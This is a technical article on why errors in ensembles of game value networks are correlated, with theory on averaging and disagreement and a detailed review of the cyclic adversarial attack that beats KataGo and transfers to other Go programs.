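# Correlated errors and adversarial transfer in ensembles of value networks

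## Value networks, ensembles and the assumption of independent errors

A value network is a neural network that estimates the result of a game from a given position. Its output is a single number, usually on a scale where +1 is a win for the player whose turn it is, −1 is a loss, and values in between stand for a draw or an uncertain outcome. Game programs use these estimates to compare lines of play that are too long to follow to the end. A single network can be badly wrong about a position, so a common remedy is to use an ensemble of several networks, called members, that all learn the same task. A program may average the members' outputs or treat a wide spread among them as a sign that the estimate is unreliable. Both uses assume that the members do not all make the same mistake.

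### How the network learns and how search uses it

Many current programs follow the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, shogi and Go without any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network with two outputs, a probability for each legal move (the policy) and the value v. The network starts from random weights, and the program plays both sides of each game. The result under the rules, z = −1, 0 or +1, becomes the label for every position in the game. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error (z − v)², together with a similar term for the policy. If ten games pass through much the same position and the side to move wins seven and loses three, the value that minimizes the squared error is 0.4. For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games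 against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) adds that each new batch of games tends to be slightly better than the stored ones, because search improves on the network's choices.

These labels record the results of games between two copies of the same program, which may differ from the results of perfect play. If neither copy finds the refutation of a bad plan, lost positions are labelled as wins, and every network trained on those games learns the same mistake. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) similarly note in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* that errors in the policy and the value feed into the search that produces the next round of training data.

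During play, the program uses the network in a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. Each simulation moves down the tree, picking the move with the highest Q + U at every position. Q is the average value that earlier simulations found behind the move. U is a bonus equal to c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N), where P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, ΣN is the total over all moves at that position, and c is a constant. When the simulation reaches a new position, called a leaf, the network estimates its value, and the program includes that value in the running average of every move on the path. (Programs flip the sign from one level to the next, since a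 gain for one player is a loss for the other.) If three simulations behind a move return +0.6, +0.2 and −0.2, its Q is +0.2. After the last simulation, the program chooses its move according to the visit counts. Search can therefore overrule the network, since a move that looked promising may turn out to allow a strong reply, as *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes.

Silver and colleagues argue that averaging is one reason the method tolerates an imperfect network. They say that approximation errors "tend to cancel out" over a large subtree, whereas the older alpha-beta search passes the largest errors up to the root. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, randomly rotated or reflected the Go board before each evaluation so that errors tied to one orientation would average out too.

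This already assumes independent errors within a single network. The assumption is reasonable for errors that vary from leaf to leaf. But if the network misjudges a group of stones present in every leaf, each value contains the same error and so does the average. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) allows for this when estimating the uncertainty of a searched value. It averages the uncertainties of the individual simulations, with no discount for their number, so the bound holds even if all the errors are perfectly correlated.

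### Good play with bad values

In a large game, nobody knows the true value of most positions, which makes a value network hard to check. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check completely. Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero on it for 500,000 games, with 25 simulations per move, and then tested it in matches against a perfect opponent. The program soon played optimally, which means a draw against such an opponent. For every legal position, they also computed the squared difference between the network's value and the true one, a number between 0 and 4. This error can exceed 1 only if the position is won or lost and the network's value has the wrong sign.

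Many positions had such errors. The distribution of errors had one bump above 1.0 and another above 3.5, and an error of 3.5 corresponds to a value of about −0.87 for a won position. Grupen and colleagues report that their improved method had errors above 3.0 on 0.6% of positions, 6.9 times fewer than plain AlphaZero, which implies that the plain AlphaZero network was confidently wrong on about 4% of positions. The errors were largest on positions that were visited rarely or never in training. Grupen and colleagues' measure of how badly the values generalised averaged 1.44, whereas a network that output 0 for every position could never exceed 1.

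A program can play perfectly on such values because its policy and search can compensate for them. In some of the examples, the policy picked the winning move while the value network predicted a loss. The game is also small enough that simulations soon reach finished games, which the rules score exactly. Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), reports that the program's results dropped considerably when it chose moves from its policy alone, without search. Playing strength is therefore weak evidence of the value network's accuracy. The percentages should not be applied to Go, where the networks are far larger and the positions far more varied.

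The network seems to make these errors more because it lacks experience of the positions than because it is too small. When Grupen and colleagues started the training games from random legal positions, so that the network met every position many times, errors above 3.0 almost disappeared. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four, where a solver can supply the true values. They ranked positions by how often they occurred in the programs' games. Frequency fell roughly as a power of rank, with an exponent between 0.8 and 1.0, so a few positions were very common and a great many were rare. Random play produced much the same curve, which suggests that the game tree's branching produces it, not any program's style. The average value error rose as positions became rarer, even though rare positions mostly come late in the game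 and take a solver less time. Larger networks had smaller errors but followed the same trend.

This matters for ensembles because separately trained networks will tend to lack experience of the same kinds of position. Suppose that each of five members gives the wrong sign on 4% of positions. If those errors are independent across all positions, all five members are wrong on about one position in ten million. Now suppose that each member has the same overall error rate, but all the errors fall in the rarest tenth of positions. Each member is wrong on 40% of those positions, still independently of the others. All five are then wrong on about one position in a thousand overall, which is ten thousand times as often. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that members' errors can coincide without the members influencing one another.

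Grupen and colleagues provide a first hint that real networks make errors on the same positions. On a 4×4 version of tic-tac-toe, they made a trained program play itself 100,000 times, always choosing the move that its search rated lowest, and collected the endgame positions with a squared error above 1. They report more than 10,000 positions with such errors "in each of three separately trained AlphaZero models". The wording suggests that these were the same positions each time, in which case all three networks got the sign wrong on every one of them. They do not report how many positions only one or two of the networks misjudged, so we cannot tell how strongly the errors were correlated.

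### Averaging, disagreement and the lower confidence bound

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gives the standard recipe for an ensemble of neural networks. All members of a deep ensemble have the same architecture and train on the whole data set. They differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data, both of which depend on the random seed. The recommended size is five members. For value networks, this means five networks trained on the same self-play games. Two programs that each generated their own games differ in their training data as well as their seeds.

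Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried giving each ensemble member different data by training it on a random sample drawn with replacement. Each member then saw only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the results got worse. They also cite an older result on random forests (ensembles of decision trees), where the bound on the ensemble's error depends on the strength of the individual trees and the correlation between them. Resampling makes the members less correlated but also weaker, and for their networks the loss in strength outweighed the reduction in correlation.

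The simplest way to use the ensemble is to average its members' value estimates. Averaging reduces the errors specific to each member but not the errors they share, so it helps less when the members' errors are more correlated.

The second use relies on disagreement, usually measured as the standard deviation of the members' outputs. On familiar positions, training on the labels brings all members to nearly the same value. Far from the training data, no labels constrain them, and the hope is that their different starting weights will lead to visibly different values. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wanted high uncertainty on inputs unlike the training data, but they also wrote that it is "not obvious when and why" an ensemble should provide it. In one of their small experiments, on twenty noisy points from a cubic curve, the spread among networks trained only to reduce squared error was a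 poorer measure of uncertainty than the one they obtained by training each network to output a variance as well. This result bears directly on value networks because AlphaZero's value output is also trained with plain squared error.

The lower confidence bound combines the two uses into a cautious estimate by subtracting a chosen multiple of the members' disagreement from the mean of their values. A program that ranks moves by this bound avoids positions on which the members differ. Adding a bonus for uncertainty can also help. Miłoś, Kuciński and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-sensitive Learning and Planning with Ensembles*, did this in an AlphaZero-style search with an ensemble of value functions, which drew the search towards unfamiliar states. It worked well on puzzles where the only real reward comes after a long sequence of correct moves. Training partly corrects this optimism because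 the program visits the overrated states and learns from the results, but in a competitive game it may discover the error only by losing.

Three invented positions show how the lower confidence bound behaves with five members and a multiple of 2:

| Position | Members' values | Mean | Disagreement | Lower confidence bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.57 | +1 |
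| B | 0.9, 0.8, −0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.42 | −0.35 | −1 |
| C | 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.57 | −1 |

In B the mean is wrong but the members disagree, so the bound drops below zero. The outputs for C are identical to those for A, so no rule that uses only the outputs can separate them, however large a multiple it subtracts. The method depends on cases like C being rare.

### Where the positions come from

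How rare errors are depends on the source of the positions, and experiments use three kinds. Ordinary test positions come from the same source as the training data, such as new games that the program plays against itself. Off-distribution positions are rare or absent in the training data, but nobody chose them for causing errors. Adversarial positions are legal positions that an opponent has chosen because they make a network err. In the cyclic attack on Go programs, for example, professional-level programs lose to a plan that amateurs can counter.

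Kong and colleagues illustrate the gap between the first two. They trained AlphaZero on Connect Four with three random seeds and compared its moves with those of a perfect solver. In the program's own games, 78.5% of 2,165 moves matched, compared with 58.9% in 56 positions reached by random legal moves. With so few positions, the second figure could easily be off by 13 percentage points in either direction. Both figures also concern moves chosen after search, not raw values. The difference is in the same direction as in the tic-tac-toe and Connect Four results on value error.

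The 4×4 experiment by Grupen and colleagues is harder to classify. They call their procedure adversarial, but it always plays the lowest-rated move, regardless of where the value network errs, so it generates off-distribution positions. They selected for error only afterwards, by discarding the positions that the network evaluated accurately. The average error of 2.63 that they report is therefore an average over a selected set and does not measure how often such errors occur.

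An ensemble that does well on random unfamiliar positions may still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack. An average over many positions is a sensible measure for ordinary and off-distribution positions, but a shared error on one position in a thousand barely changes it. An opponent needs only one such position, provided it can arise in play, and can return to it in every game. An opponent with access to all the members can also search for positions on which they agree but are wrong.

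The assumption of independent errors raises two questions. When one member is wrong about a position, how often are the others wrong in the same direction? Does disagreement among the members reveal the error? Answering the first question requires comparing a second member's error rate on positions the first member gets wrong with its error rate overall. If errors were independent, the two rates would be equal. In a won position, every error points downwards, so errors automatically agree in direction. Counting values with the wrong sign is therefore more informative.

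Answering the second part requires comparing how much the members disagree on positions that most of them misjudge with how much they disagree on positions that most of them judge correctly. The answers to the two parts can differ. If three members give a lost position +0.1, +0.5 and +0.9, all three are wrong and so is their average, but their standard deviation of 0.33 might still be large enough to make a cautious program re-examine the position.

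## Theory: what shared errors do to averages, cautious estimates and disagreement

Silver and colleagues did not measure how much errors cancel when AlphaZero's search averages its evaluations, but a short calculation gives the conditions for cancellation. The same calculation applies to an ensemble, which averages over members instead of positions in a search tree.

### How much an average removes

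Let the error of an evaluation be the network's value minus the true value. Suppose that over some set of positions the errors have mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that any two errors in the average have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of M such errors consists of M terms of σ² and M(M − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the mean:

Var(mean error) = σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / M)

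For positive ρ, we can treat each error as the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging divides the private variance by M and leaves the shared variance unchanged.

AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per search in its training games. Suppose the 800 leaf values have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors are uncorrelated, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.007. If the correlation between errors is 0.1, the standard deviation of the average rises to 0.064, and running ten times as many simulations would lower it by less than 1%. Some correlation is likely because the leaves of one tree descend from the same position.

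Suppose an ensemble has five members, each with an error standard deviation of σ = 0.2, and the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.6. The variance of their average is 0.04 × (0.6 + 0.4/5) = 0.0272, so its standard deviation is about 0.165, compared with 0.089 for five independent members. Adding more members helps very little, because the standard deviation can never fall below σ√ρ, or 0.155. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) derives the same floor in a study of shortened benchmarks, where adding more models that behave alike does not remove the correlated part.

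The loss can also be expressed as the effective number of members, M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ), which is the number of independent members whose average would be equally accurate. In the example it is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. As M grows it approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.6 the average of even a thousand members is less accurate than the average of two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and they called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

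Measurements in other fields suggest that such losses are common. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) reports that pools of four distinct models for outlining structures in medical images were equivalent, on average, to between 1.6 and 3.0 independent models, depending on the task and how failure was defined. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports that four "judges", models that score a language model's answers, were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. These figures do not carry over to value networks, whose correlation has to be measured directly.

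A program that runs an ensemble inside a search averages over members and leaves at once, and the two averages remove different errors. Suppose that the variance of 0.04 splits into four equal parts. With five members and 800 leaves:

- An error common to all members at all leaves keeps its variance of 0.01.
- An error that belongs to one member but recurs at every leaf falls to 0.002.
- An error that belongs to one leaf but affects every member falls to about 0.00001.
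- An error specific to one member at one leaf practically vanishes.

The total corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.11, nearly all of it from the common error.

The correlation is also an average over positions, and it does not determine how often all members fail together. In the previous section's invented example, each of five members gave the wrong sign on 4% of positions, with all the errors in the rarest tenth. All five were wrong on about 0.1% of positions, and the correlation between two members' failures was 0.375. Suppose instead that all five fail on the same 1.5% of positions and each fails independently on another 2.5%. Each member's error rate is still 4% and the correlation is still 0.375, but all five fail together fifteen times as often. For an opponent who needs one bad position, the rate of joint failure matters more than ρ. Afrin and Shihab warn against reading their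 covariance results as a guarantee about joint failures.

### Choosing the move with the highest value

A program that compares moves tends to choose ones it overestimates. Suppose that thirty moves are equally good, that errors are normally distributed and independent from move to move, and that the program picks the move with the highest average value across its five members. It then picks the move with the largest positive error. The largest of thirty independent normal errors averages 2.04 standard deviations above zero. If the members' errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.089, so the program overestimates its chosen move by 2.04 × 0.089, or about 0.18. If the correlation between members' errors is 0.6, the overestimate is about 0.34. A single network would give 0.41, and an unlimited number of equally correlated members would still give 0.32.

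Choosing among equally good moves does no harm in itself, although the inflated value may lead the program to choose this position over a better one. When the moves differ in quality, the errors can directly make the program play a worse one. If one of two moves is worse by 0.3, the program prefers it in about 0.9% of cases when the members are independent and in about 10% when they have a correlation of 0.6.

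Afrin and Shihab prove a general bound for choices of this kind. If the ensemble's error has variance v and its extremes are no more frequent than a normal distribution's, the expected overestimate of the best-looking of K candidates is at most √(2v · ln K), plus any offset that all candidates share. The offset changes the estimated value but not which candidate is chosen. In a game, an error that raises the value of every move equally therefore doesn't affect the choice of move, but an error that all ensemble members share can lead to a worse move if it favours one move over another.

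Their simulations covered 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, and the average overestimate never exceeded 56% of the bound. The candidates differed in true quality, so a high score often reflected real quality. The thirty equally good moves above are the worst case, because a high score then reflects only error.

Another test used real judges to score answers to school mathematics problems. Ensembles of five judges selected slightly better answers than single judges did, and overestimated the selected answers less. Taking the minimum score or subtracting a penalty for uncertainty did not detectably improve the selected answers compared with taking the plain mean. The test had only 120 problems and used a model that rarely solved them, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

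The bound holds if the candidates come from a fixed source. It also holds for a search that adapts to earlier results, as long as the errors remain centred on zero and equally limited given everything the search has already seen. An opponent can break that condition by finding a position that the ensemble overrates and steering play back to it. The figures of 0.18 and 0.34 therefore describe an unlucky choice among ordinary moves, and a deliberate attack can cause much larger errors.

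### The identity that links error and disagreement

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave an exact relation between an ensemble's error and its members' disagreement. For one position, let fᵢ be the value from member i, f̄ the mean of the members' values, and y the true value. Then:

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

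The proof splits each member's error into two parts, fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), then squares both sides and averages over the members. The cross term is 2(f̄ − y) times the average of (fᵢ − f̄), and that average is zero because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The members' average squared error is therefore the spread plus the ensemble's squared error, and rearranging gives the identity. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the same proof for weighted averages.

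The identity holds however the errors arise. It applies to networks like AlphaZero's, which learn by minimizing squared error. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) notes that later work extends it to a family of other measures, including the logarithmic score for probabilities.

Since the spread cannot be negative, the ensemble's squared error is never larger than its members' average, though it may be larger than the best member's. In the previous section's table, the members valued position B at 0.9, 0.8, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and its true value was −1. Their average squared error is 2.43, their spread (the square of the disagreement) is 0.18, and the ensemble's squared error is 2.25. Averaging removes only 0.18 of the squared error, and the ensemble still gives a lost position a favourable value of 0.5.

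Now suppose that B had been a win. The members' average squared error would be 0.43 and the ensemble's 0.25, but the spread would still be 0.18 because it depends only on the members' outputs, not on the true value. A program can therefore compute disagreement on any position without knowing the right answer, but disagreement carries no direct information about an error that all members share.

The ensemble's squared error cannot be negative, so the members' average squared error is at least as large as their spread. Strong disagreement therefore proves that some members are wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby pointed out that weak disagreement does not show whether the members are right, and that members with a strong common bias will agree even on inputs outside the training set.

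They also had evidence that the warning can be useful. They trained five small networks on samples of a square wave, a function that jumps between two levels, and found that disagreement followed the error fairly closely. Choosing new training examples where the networks disagreed most reduced the error faster than choosing them at random. The labels were correct and the networks erred because they had too few examples, which is the case where one would expect disagreement to work best.

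### When agreement hides the error

The variance formula and the identity together show how the warning weakens as errors become more alike. If every member has error variance σ², the ensemble's expected squared error and the expected spread add up to σ² whatever the correlation. A higher correlation therefore reduces the spread, which a program can measure, and increases the ensemble's expected squared error by the same amount. The table gives typical (root-mean-square) sizes of the error and the spread for five members with σ = 0.2.

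| Error correlation ρ | Effective members | Ensemble's error | Disagreement | Error ÷ disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.089 | 0.179 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.133 | 0.150 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.165 | 0.113 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.192 | 0.057 | 3.4 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.199 | 0.018 | 11.1 |

As the ensemble becomes less accurate, its members disagree less, which makes its estimates look more certain. The last column shows the multiple of the disagreement that a lower confidence bound must subtract to cover an error of typical size. A programmer who tunes this multiple on ordinary positions, where the correlation is 0.6, might choose 2 or 3. On positions where the correlation is 0.99, that multiple covers at most a quarter of the typical error.

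In an invented extreme case, a position is lost, with a true value of −1, but five members value it at 0.90, 0.93, 0.88, 0.94 and 0.91. Their mean is 0.912, and their standard deviation is 0.021 when dividing by M, or 0.024 with the small-sample correction, which divides by M − 1. Even with the larger figure, the mean minus two standard deviations is 0.864, so a program using this cautious estimate would still play into the position. By the identity, the average squared error is 3.6562 for the members and 3.6557 for the ensemble, so averaging barely reduces the error.

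The program would have to subtract 38 standard deviations to bring the bound below zero. Subtracting that many would also make it reject position A from the earlier table, a real win on which the members disagreed somewhat more.

Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the members' outputs alone. Given any set of true values and errors that fits the outputs, adding some amount to each position's true value and subtracting the same amount from every member's error changes the shared error but leaves the outputs, and every statistic computed from them, the same. Detecting the shared error therefore takes information from outside the ensemble or an additional assumption. In games, the rules provide such information because they score finished positions exactly, and a solver or a sufficiently deep search can sometimes carry that score back to the position in question.

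The outside information has to be accurate, or it will distort the measurement of ρ. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in the reference value looks exactly like an error shared by all members. For example, two networks might have unrelated errors of variance 0.04 in a position where the side to move wins seven games out of ten. The expected result is 0.4, and the result of a single game has a variance of 0.84. Comparing both networks with the result of one game would give an apparent correlation of 0.84/0.88, or 0.95, although the true correlation is zero.

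Comparing each network with a separate, independent game removes this distortion on average. This does not help if the players of both games make the same mistake, because both references are then wrong in the same way.

### Why networks with the same data agree: the very wide limit

The theory of very wide neural networks suggests why ρ, which we have so far taken as given, may be high when members train on the same positions and labels. Its central quantity, the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a small training step on one input changes the output on another. In a real network, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) review the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*. In that limit, the kernel stays constant during training and depends only on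 the architecture and the scale of the random weights, so every member of a deep ensemble has the same kernel.

In this limit there is a formula for the network at the end of training. Let X be the training positions, Y their labels, and f₀ the network before training. For a new position x, the kernel fixes a list of coefficients w(x), one for each training position. After training on squared error to convergence, the output is:

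f(x) = w(x) · Y + [f₀(x) − w(x) · f₀(X)]

The first term is the prediction from the labels, and it is the same for every member. The bracket is what remains of each member's random initialization, and it contains no labels. It averages to zero over many members and accounts for all of their disagreement.

Suppose there is one training position, its label is +1, and the coefficient for a new position is 0.8. One member initially outputs 0.2 on the training position and 0.1 on the new one. Its bracket is 0.1 − 0.16 = −0.06, so after training it outputs 0.74 on the new position. Another member initially outputs −0.1 on both, so its bracket is −0.02 and it ends at 0.78. If the label should have been −1, training on the correct label would have produced −0.86 and −0.82. The two members differ by 0.04 with either label.

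The shared error is the gap between w(x) · Y and the true value, and the private error is the term in brackets. Adding members averages out the private errors and brings the ensemble closer to w(x) · Y, even if that value is wrong. On a training position the private error is exactly zero, so all members repeat the label even if it is false. On a position that the kernel links only weakly to the training data, the coefficients are small, and the members disagree because their random initializations still affect their outputs. This disagreement can reveal that a position is unfamiliar, but not that the labels of familiar positions were wrong or that the architecture extends correct labels to a position where they no longer apply.

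Earlier work had shown that the members' spread in this limit does not match the uncertainty from a proper Bayesian calculation. To correct this, He and colleagues added a random, untrainable function to each member, which makes the predictions more cautious. Their formula for the corrected spread still contains no labels. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) applies the same limit to ensembles of value functions in reinforcement learning. These networks produce some of their own training labels, and it matters whether the members share them.

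Networks in game programs depart from this idealised limit in several ways. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) shows that a finite-width network's kernel is random, and that this randomness affects the members' outputs. Each member then has its own coefficients w(x) and extends the labels to new positions a little differently, so the labels do affect how much the members disagree. But reversing the sign of every label would leave this part of the spread unchanged, so this part does not directly measure whether the labels are right either.

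Real networks also change their kernels during training as they learn features of the game, and two members may learn different features. That could lower the correlation of their errors by an amount the theory does not predict. The theory proves that members can agree completely on a false value without any fault in their training, but it does not show how often value networks do so.

### Assuming the worst correlation

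When ρ is unknown, a program can still put an upper bound on its uncertainty. Oren and colleagues do this in their version of Monte Carlo tree search. Because one network evaluates all the leaves, they do not assume that the results of different simulations are uncorrelated. They use the fact that the covariance of two quantities is never larger than the product of their standard deviations. Applying this to every pair of simulations shows that the standard deviation of the average is at most the average of the standard deviations. For three simulations with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the bound is 0.2, whereas independence would give 0.12.

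This is the variance formula with ρ set to 1, extended to errors of unequal size. The drawback is that 800 simulations with a standard deviation of 0.2 each still give a bound of 0.2. Oren and colleagues designed the method for exploration, where exaggerated uncertainty mostly leads to wasted attempts. They also suggest subtracting the same quantity to get cautious estimates, but their experiments concern exploration. A game program that subtracted it might reject sound moves whose leaf errors would have cancelled.

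The bound is also only as reliable as the uncertainties that go into it. The derivation treats the network's estimates as unbiased, so that their variance represents the whole error. In their experiments, Oren and colleagues based the uncertainty on how unfamiliar a state was, for example by counting earlier visits, rather than on ensemble disagreement. If a program used disagreement and every leaf resembled the lost position above, each simulation would have a standard deviation of 0.024, and the bound for their average would also be 0.024. Assuming perfect correlation between leaves does not correct for the error when the ensemble members agree on the wrong value at each leaf.

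## One weakness shared by separately built Go programs

The theory does not settle how often separately trained value networks agree on a false value. Go is a well-studied case where one strategy defeats strong programs from several teams because they misjudge the same unusual shape.

### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing one large group often decides the game. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, and much of the skill in Go is judging early which groups are alive.

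In the cyclic attack, the attacker places a small group and lets the program surround it. The program's surrounding stones join into a ring, which the attacker then surrounds from outside, gradually filling its liberties. For a long time the program could save the ring, most simply by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the ring can no longer escape. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an amateur would defend correctly almost every time.

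Wang, Gleave and colleagues discovered the attack by training an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). For most of a game against this attack, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, which is a value above +0.98. This estimate is correct at first, because KataGo is far ahead and would win if it defended the ring. After its decisive mistake the position is lost, but the value stays close to that of a certain win, often until one move before the capture.

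### Training an opponent for a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's weights fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position. In its tree search, it used its own network on its own turns and picked replies from KataGo's policy on KataGo's turns. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo, training began against early checkpoints (saved copies of the network from earlier in its training), then moved on to stronger ones, and then to opponents that searched more.

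The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which found the ring. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It won 973 of 1,000 games against the 2022 KataGo network with 4,096 visits (search steps) per move, but it loses to amateurs.

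More search helped KataGo but did not remove the weakness. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move. In five positions from games it had lost, KataGo did not find a winning move even with a billion visits. Averaging does not help when every leaf contains the same misjudged group, so search corrects the value only if it reaches the capture. KataGo had misplayed ten positions with 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight of them. Adversaries trained against deeper search set longer traps, and the average distance from the decisive mistake to the capture grew from 6.4 to 8.4 moves.

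### The same attack on other programs

To test whether other programs shared KataGo's weakness, Wang and colleagues played the adversary against two other open-source programs without retraining it (zero-shot transfer). It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo used 80,000 simulations, enough for both to play at a superhuman level. With so few games, the true rates could be anywhere from about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and 1% to 8% for ELF OpenGo.

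These win rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should never beat these programs at all. The adversary also won by large margins. The website shows two wins against Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points. The board has 361 points and White gets a bonus of 6.5, so the adversary must have controlled the whole board by the end.

People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on a public server, which was based on KataGo, and won even after giving it nine free stones at the start. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 visits per move. Others have since used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. Wang and colleagues do not say how many attempts those wins took, so the results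 don't show how often the attack succeeds against these programs.

All of these programs belong to the same family of designs, and the open-source ones use convolutional networks. A convolutional layer updates its description of each point from nearby points, so information needs many layers to cross the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a program around a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and updates each patch using all the others in every layer. They trained it from random weights, using only games it played against itself, but kept KataGo's input features, output layers and training recipe. With 65,536 visits per move, it won two of three games against professionals.

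The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer when the transformer used 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then retuned the adversary by continuing its training against the transformer. The retuned version won 78% of games, even though the transformer now used 65,536 visits. Retuning took nearly three quarters as much computing as the transformer's own training.

As a control, they also trained a small convolutional program from scratch with the same settings. It was highly vulnerable to the adversary retuned on the transformer. The attack transferred even though the two programs had different architectures, starting weights and self-play games, much like the members of a deliberately varied ensemble.

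### Low transfer rates before retuning

The table compares attacks built for some other network with attacks retuned on the opponent itself. The two KataGo rows come from a contest with David Wu, KataGo's developer. In December 2022 he began starting some of KataGo's training games from ring positions, 0.08% of them at first. By May 2023 the original adversary no longer won against KataGo with search, but a retuned version did. He later added positions from newer attacks, and a newly tuned adversary broke that defence too.

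| Opponent | Wins by an adversary built for another network | Wins by an adversary retuned on this opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% (1,600 visits) | 47% (4,096 visits) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096 visits) | 75% (4,096 visits) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |
| Leela Zero | 6.1% (up to 40,000 visits) | no result |
| ELF OpenGo | 3.5% (80,000 simulations) | no result |

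In all three cases with a retuned adversary, its win rate before retuning was close to zero and did not predict its later win rate. Win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo started higher, and neither program was trained on ring positions, so it would be surprising if they turned out to be much harder to beat.

The low rates may be because the adversary had partly memorised sequences that work only against KataGo's replies. Its search uses KataGo's network to predict the opponent, so it often mispredicts the moves of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The attack is also sensitive to changes within KataGo. Adversaries trained on the 2022 network and on a weaker, earlier checkpoint each did better against the network they were trained on. Retuning the adversary on the May 2023 network lowered its win rate against the 2022 network from 97% to 56%, but it could still beat both.

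Memorised sequences cannot fully explain Pelrine's results, because he had no access to the programs' networks during play and adjusted his moves to each opponent. He took only the plan from the adversary. Most plausibly, the programs share a misjudgement of rings, but the exact moves that lead each program into a fatal ring differ.

The win rate then understates how much of the value error is shared. A game is lost only if the program builds a ring, misjudges it, and faces an adversary able to complete the capture. Suppose that a program misjudges every ring, but builds one in only a fifth of its games, and that the adversary completes the capture in a quarter of those. The program would lose 5% of its games with a value network that is wrong about all rings. These numbers are invented, but Wang and colleagues describe games of both kinds:

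- In all ten games they examined in which KataGo escaped, the adversary had built a ring or something one stone short of it. In four of them it could have captured the ring but let KataGo save it, in some cases because it had expected a different reply.
- An early KataGo checkpoint often escaped another attack on a large group because it made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead. It did not seem to see the trap.

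An attack can fail completely against a network that shares the error behind it. Tseng and colleagues later trained an adversary that induces KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, after which the rule against repeating a position stops KataGo from taking a stone back. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but none against the 2022 network or the transformer, even when they used only four visits. Yet Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the positions from the gift attack.

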